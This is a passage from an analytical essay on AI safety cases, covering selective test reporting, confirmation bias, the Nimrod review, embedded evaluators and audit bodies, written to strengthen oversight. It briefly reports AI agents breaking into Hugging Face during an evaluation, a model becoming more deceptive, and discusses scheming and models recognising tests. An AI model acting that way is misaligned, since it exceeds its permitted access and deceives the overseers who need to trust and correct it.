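The developer need not intend to deceive anyone. A team might run one test suite, see the model fail, decide the questions were ambiguous and try another. If it stops at the first pass or after five failures, the calculation is the same. Each reason for dismissing a failure may be sound, but the team is unlikely to look as hard for ambiguous questions in a suite the model passed.

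Publishing all five results would give readers much more information:

| Suites passed | What the five results together favour | Reader's confidence in safety, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safe, by about 1,800 to 1 | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | Safe, by about 51 to 1 | 98% |
| 3 | Safe, by about 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| 2 | Unsafe, by about 25 to 1 | 4% |
| 1 | Unsafe, by about 910 to 1 | 0.1% |

A developer could publish the same single pass whether it ran one test suite or five. If readers know that it ran five and reported one, they should suspect that the system failed the other four, since the developer had every reason to report any other passes. This suspicion gives an honest developer a motive to publish every result, but only if readers know how many suites it ran.

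Real test suites are seldom independent. If the system always passed all five or failed all five, reporting only one pass would hide nothing, but the other four suites would add no information. The selection problem is worst when developers run many different tests, as reviewers want them to.

### Trying to show that the system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), they include confirmation bias and the habit of seeking assurance after the fact. An author who presumes that the system is safe enough will collect supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. Leveson proposes that people instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

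A failed attempt to break a system can be better evidence of safety than a successful search for signs of safety. The following figures are invented, but they show why. Suppose an engineer looking for signs of safety would find them in 95 per cent of safe systems and 80 per cent of unsafe ones. Finding them would then favour safety by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 to 1. Suppose she instead tries to make the system fail, and would find a serious fault in 70 per cent of unsafe systems and raise a false alarm in about 5 per cent of safe ones. Finding nothing would then favour safety by about 3.2 to 1. The attempt has to be competent, because a lazy one would find nothing in either kind of system.

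Leveson also worries that a well-organised argument may lead a regulator to think like its authors instead of acting as their adversary. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes* (2014), Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the US regulator, some of whom work for the manufacturers, don't suffer badly from this bias if it is such a big problem. He was relying on the industry's record before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which was better than it is now. A participant who summed up the dispute said the real scientific disagreement was about how an explicit argument affects bias. Researchers could test this effect by giving two groups of reviewers the same flawed system, one with a safety case and one with only the underlying evidence, and counting how many in each group find the flaw.

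Some supporters of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the risk of confirmation bias credible, though they reject as false the objection that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had written the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

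Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official 2009 review, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* mentions design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989, and earlier incidents that should have served as warnings.

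The 30 years of flying were weak evidence about a rare fire. Even if the whole fleet had flown for 30 years without a fire, the rate could still have been as high as one every ten years, at 95 per cent confidence. The people who wrote the safety case treated this record as settling the conclusion, and the safety case became paperwork to support it.

The independent adviser did not prevent the failure either. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed further faults of the military regime, including routine outsourcing to industry, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process. An auditor who checks only the process can approve a safety case that misses the main danger. A customer can also have as strong an interest in a favourable verdict as a manufacturer. The ministry helped write the case and wanted to keep flying the aircraft.

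The review recommended calling safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would start from the dangers. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Anthropic chose the name "risk report" for much the same reason, but then surveyed its staff with questions that could not rule the danger out. A better name may help a little, but it doesn't make anyone look for evidence of danger.

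### Whether a safety case merely confirms

The AI researchers Bowen and colleagues objected that, under the ministry's standards, testing can stop once an evaluator confirms a single compelling safety case. Feakins and colleagues call this a straw man, because the ministry expects safety work to continue after release. They think safety case authors who find a hazard while the design can still change should first try to remove it, and have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable only if that fails.

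Building the safety case early, alongside the model, is a good answer to the complaint about assurance after the fact. The Nimrod case is no test of this approach, because the aircraft was already decades old when its safety case was written. Starting early is a weaker answer to confirmation bias, since a team that has worked on a model and its safety case for two years may be more attached to both than a team that arrives at the end. It also doesn't stop the developer from leaving out failed tests. Feakins and colleagues describe how a safety case ought to work, and critics can accept their description but doubt that a company racing its competitors will follow it.

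### Greenblatt's forecast

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will make strong enough safety cases in time. In 2025 he considered AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. If companies built it within four years, he put the chance that they would succeed in making "high-assurance" safety cases for it at under 20 per cent. By his standard, a company's AI should add less than 0.25 per cent to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, over the company's whole lifetime.

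His first reason is that the company would probably have to protect its model against theft by the most capable states, which he expected no company to manage within four years. His second is scheming. Even if all the evidence turned out favourable, which he thought unlikely, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that the model was scheming only to about 3 per cent. That is 12 times his limit, so the company would need another argument that cut the risk to a twelfth. Controls on the model might provide one, but he saw perhaps a 40 per cent chance that even a tenfold reduction would be infeasible for a company that had to stay competitive.

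He also expects that companies without such a case would carry on. A pause might have to last many years, which would end a company's position at the frontier. In many circumstances he would not even want the most responsible company to pause, because it could use its models to reduce the risk from others. He thinks writing safety cases is bad for researchers' judgment, because it makes them argue that a model is safe. He would rather they analyse risk and design tests that could produce clear evidence of danger.

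The last point is close to Leveson's. Greenblatt wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence, and Feakins and colleagues reply, as they do to other critics, that a proper safety case is a way to do that throughout development. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote an early paper on AI safety cases, says that thinking about them improved his understanding by making him consider failures too rare to show up in tests but common enough to matter in use.

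Clymer is also more hopeful about what developers can show. He believes they could already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse, and that with a few years of careful research they might become more than 90 per cent confident that even a superintelligent system was safe. But the two men disagree less than it seems, because 90 per cent confidence leaves a doubt of 10 per cent, which is 40 times Greenblatt's limit. Greenblatt acknowledges that a limit of 5 per cent would be easier to meet, but he still thinks such a case would need security that companies are unlikely to have in time.

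Events since then support Greenblatt's forecast about how companies would behave more than his forecast about whether they could make a strong safety case. Anthropic no longer promises to stop when a verdict is unresolved, and OpenAI's September pause was short. But OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which it might not have done if it thought they were useless. If Greenblatt is right that companies can't make a strong case, reviewers still have a reason to ask for one, because the public would learn which part of the argument the developer couldn't support.

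### Three kinds of claimant

The same evidence can deserve more or less trust depending on who presents it. A developer profits if people believe its claim that its model is safe. It also controls the evidence and may have run tests that it does not mention. The developer should therefore have to establish the whole claim, which includes accounting for every relevant test and answering each credible defeater.

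A developer that reports a danger may be speaking against its own interest. OpenAI gave up a planned release when it said that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more deceptive, and a company would seldom invent such a finding. Suppose a developer would report deception in 60 per cent of cases where its model was deceptive and in 2 per cent of cases where it was not. The report would then be 30 times as likely if the model was deceptive as if it was not.

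A report of a dangerous capability is different, because it can also advertise the model. When OpenAI says that a model can break into well-protected systems, it takes on costly safeguards, but it also tells customers, investors and governments how powerful the model is. Suppose a company would announce such a capability in 90 per cent of cases where the model had it and, because of the publicity, in 30 per cent of cases where it did not. The announcement would then support the claim with a likelihood ratio of only 3 to 1.

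A developer that reports danger should need more or less proof depending on what it wants to do. A reasonable suspicion is enough for it to hold back its own model. If it wants the government to restrict other people's models, it should have to publish evidence that others can check, because the restrictions would harm its rivals.

Outside critics usually have little access to evidence beyond the published documents, and often none. Requiring them to prove that a system is unsafe would protect the developers that disclose least. A critic should only have to raise a specific doubt with enough support to make it credible, and the developer should then have to answer it. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case did this when they used public records of the CrowdStrike failure to challenge one of its premises. If the developer refuses access to evidence that could settle the doubt,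 reviewers should treat the doubt as unresolved.

Critics have interests too. Some want attention, some work for a rival, and some have already decided that nobody should build such systems. Requiring critics to be specific gives some protection against these interests. A developer can investigate the claim that a model recognises a certain test by its wording, but "the model might be hiding something" is too vague to answer. A critic who also asserts that the system is unacceptable must supply evidence for that claim.

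### Thresholds and test logs

A developer that sets its threshold before testing can't move it to fit the result. But it usually chooses the threshold itself and can revise its policy later. It can also turn to softer evidence when the model gets close to the threshold, as Anthropic did with its survey. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes a stricter arrangement, in which developers would map the ways a system might cause harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. Independent experts would audit this work, and a regulator would compare the results with limits fixed in advance.

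Touzet and colleagues object that a safety case does not aim to cover every possible path to harm, so it cannot replace an analysis that does. The objection matters when the developer writes the case, because the developer can argue well about the dangers it has chosen to discuss and leave out others. They leave open who would do the auditing, so their proposal does not settle who would choose or pay the experts.

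The most direct remedy for selective reporting is a log of tests. Before running a test that it may cite, the developer would record the model version, the method and the result that would count against its claim. It would then report every recorded test, including any it abandoned, with the reason. Researchers could still try things out in unrecorded experiments, but those results should count only as reasons to run a recorded test. Some details, such as instructions for dangerous tasks, would have to stay confidential, but the developer could still publish the number of tests and failures. Anyone could read such a log without being chosen or paid by the developer, but only someone with access to the company's systems could check that it is complete.

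### Counter-cases

A counter-case puts Leveson's advice into a document, and the team that reviewed DeepMind's case worked with that advice in mind. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, also recommends that reviewers list the dangers themselves before reading the developer's list, and work separately before discussing the case together, so that the first list they see doesn't limit what they think of.

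The team chose which safety case to review, and Google appears not to have selected or paid it. That made the team independent, but it had little contact with the authors and had to spend time reconstructing information that DeepMind might already have had. With closer contact, it could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing. A single round of review took four person-months, so a developer that releases a model every few weeks would have to let such a team start long before the model was finished.

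OpenAI's guidelines for training include internal "dissents (pre-mortems)", according to thezvi. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has failed and explain how it happened. The exercise takes little effort, and employees know things that outsiders don't. But OpenAI selects and pays the dissenters, so the exercise can reduce bias without reducing commercial pressure. It would be more convincing if the company published the dissents, or at least showed them to an outside reviewer.

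### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That behaviour had arisen much earlier in development, so outsiders who saw only the finished model could not have caught it.

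On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began giving this access a month later. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

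SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's August report, is in the lowest of three tiers of evaluators and needs the company's approval to publish. Such a review can still help Anthropic find mistakes, but readers should treat it as selected evidence if it is published.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess. They should also be financially and operationally independent of it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, whereas a bank does not choose its examiners. An evaluator that hopes to stay therefore has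 some reason to avoid conflict with the developer, even if it takes no money.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, recalled outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

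Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI is the most useful model for a safety case. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four such claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect any reasoning behind subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

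A developer can also influence the result by limiting what an evaluator examines, as METR's agreement with OpenAI shows. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. But it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents. With a narrow scope, an unfavourable result may never be found, so OpenAI does not need to hide it. Evaluators should therefore report what they asked to examine and what the developer refused.

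Embedding evaluators is still the best current remedy for selective reporting, because an evaluator with enough access can see the four failed suites as well as the one that passed. Its effect on commercial pressure depends on who pays the evaluator and how easily the company can end the evaluator's access. METR and SecureBio are non-profits, Accenture is a commercial firm, and thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Each published assessment should state who paid for it and who can end the evaluator's access.

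### An industry body and state audits

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The founders have not decided whether it should also test models itself. A shared list of auditors would make it harder for a developer to hire an unqualified auditor who will go along with its claims. But if the companies govern the body that accredits auditors, they will still influence who may examine them.

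SAFA, the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create, is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) explains. FINRA's members pay for it, but it answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. SAFA would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had earlier called for a body with US government backing, which would be closer to FINRA.

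The choice of people could also create conflicts of interest. Possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, though the organisers had not yet contacted everyone on their list. If Barnes took the post, METR would assess companies under standards its own founder had helped write. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, and some critics fear that SAFA will make it harder for such rivals to compete.

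A state audit law such as Illinois's can require a developer to have its claims checked, and a registry such as California's can help to exclude auditors who lack the necessary skill or have obvious conflicts of interest. But requiring an audit does not by itself make the auditor independent. If the developer can choose any firm on a list and pays it directly, the firms will compete for its business, and a firm known for unfavourable opinions may get less of it.

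A state could avoid this by assigning an auditor from its registry and paying the fee from a levy on all large developers. The developers would still pay, but none of them could reward an auditor for a favourable opinion. Drug companies already pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and they cannot choose who reads their applications.
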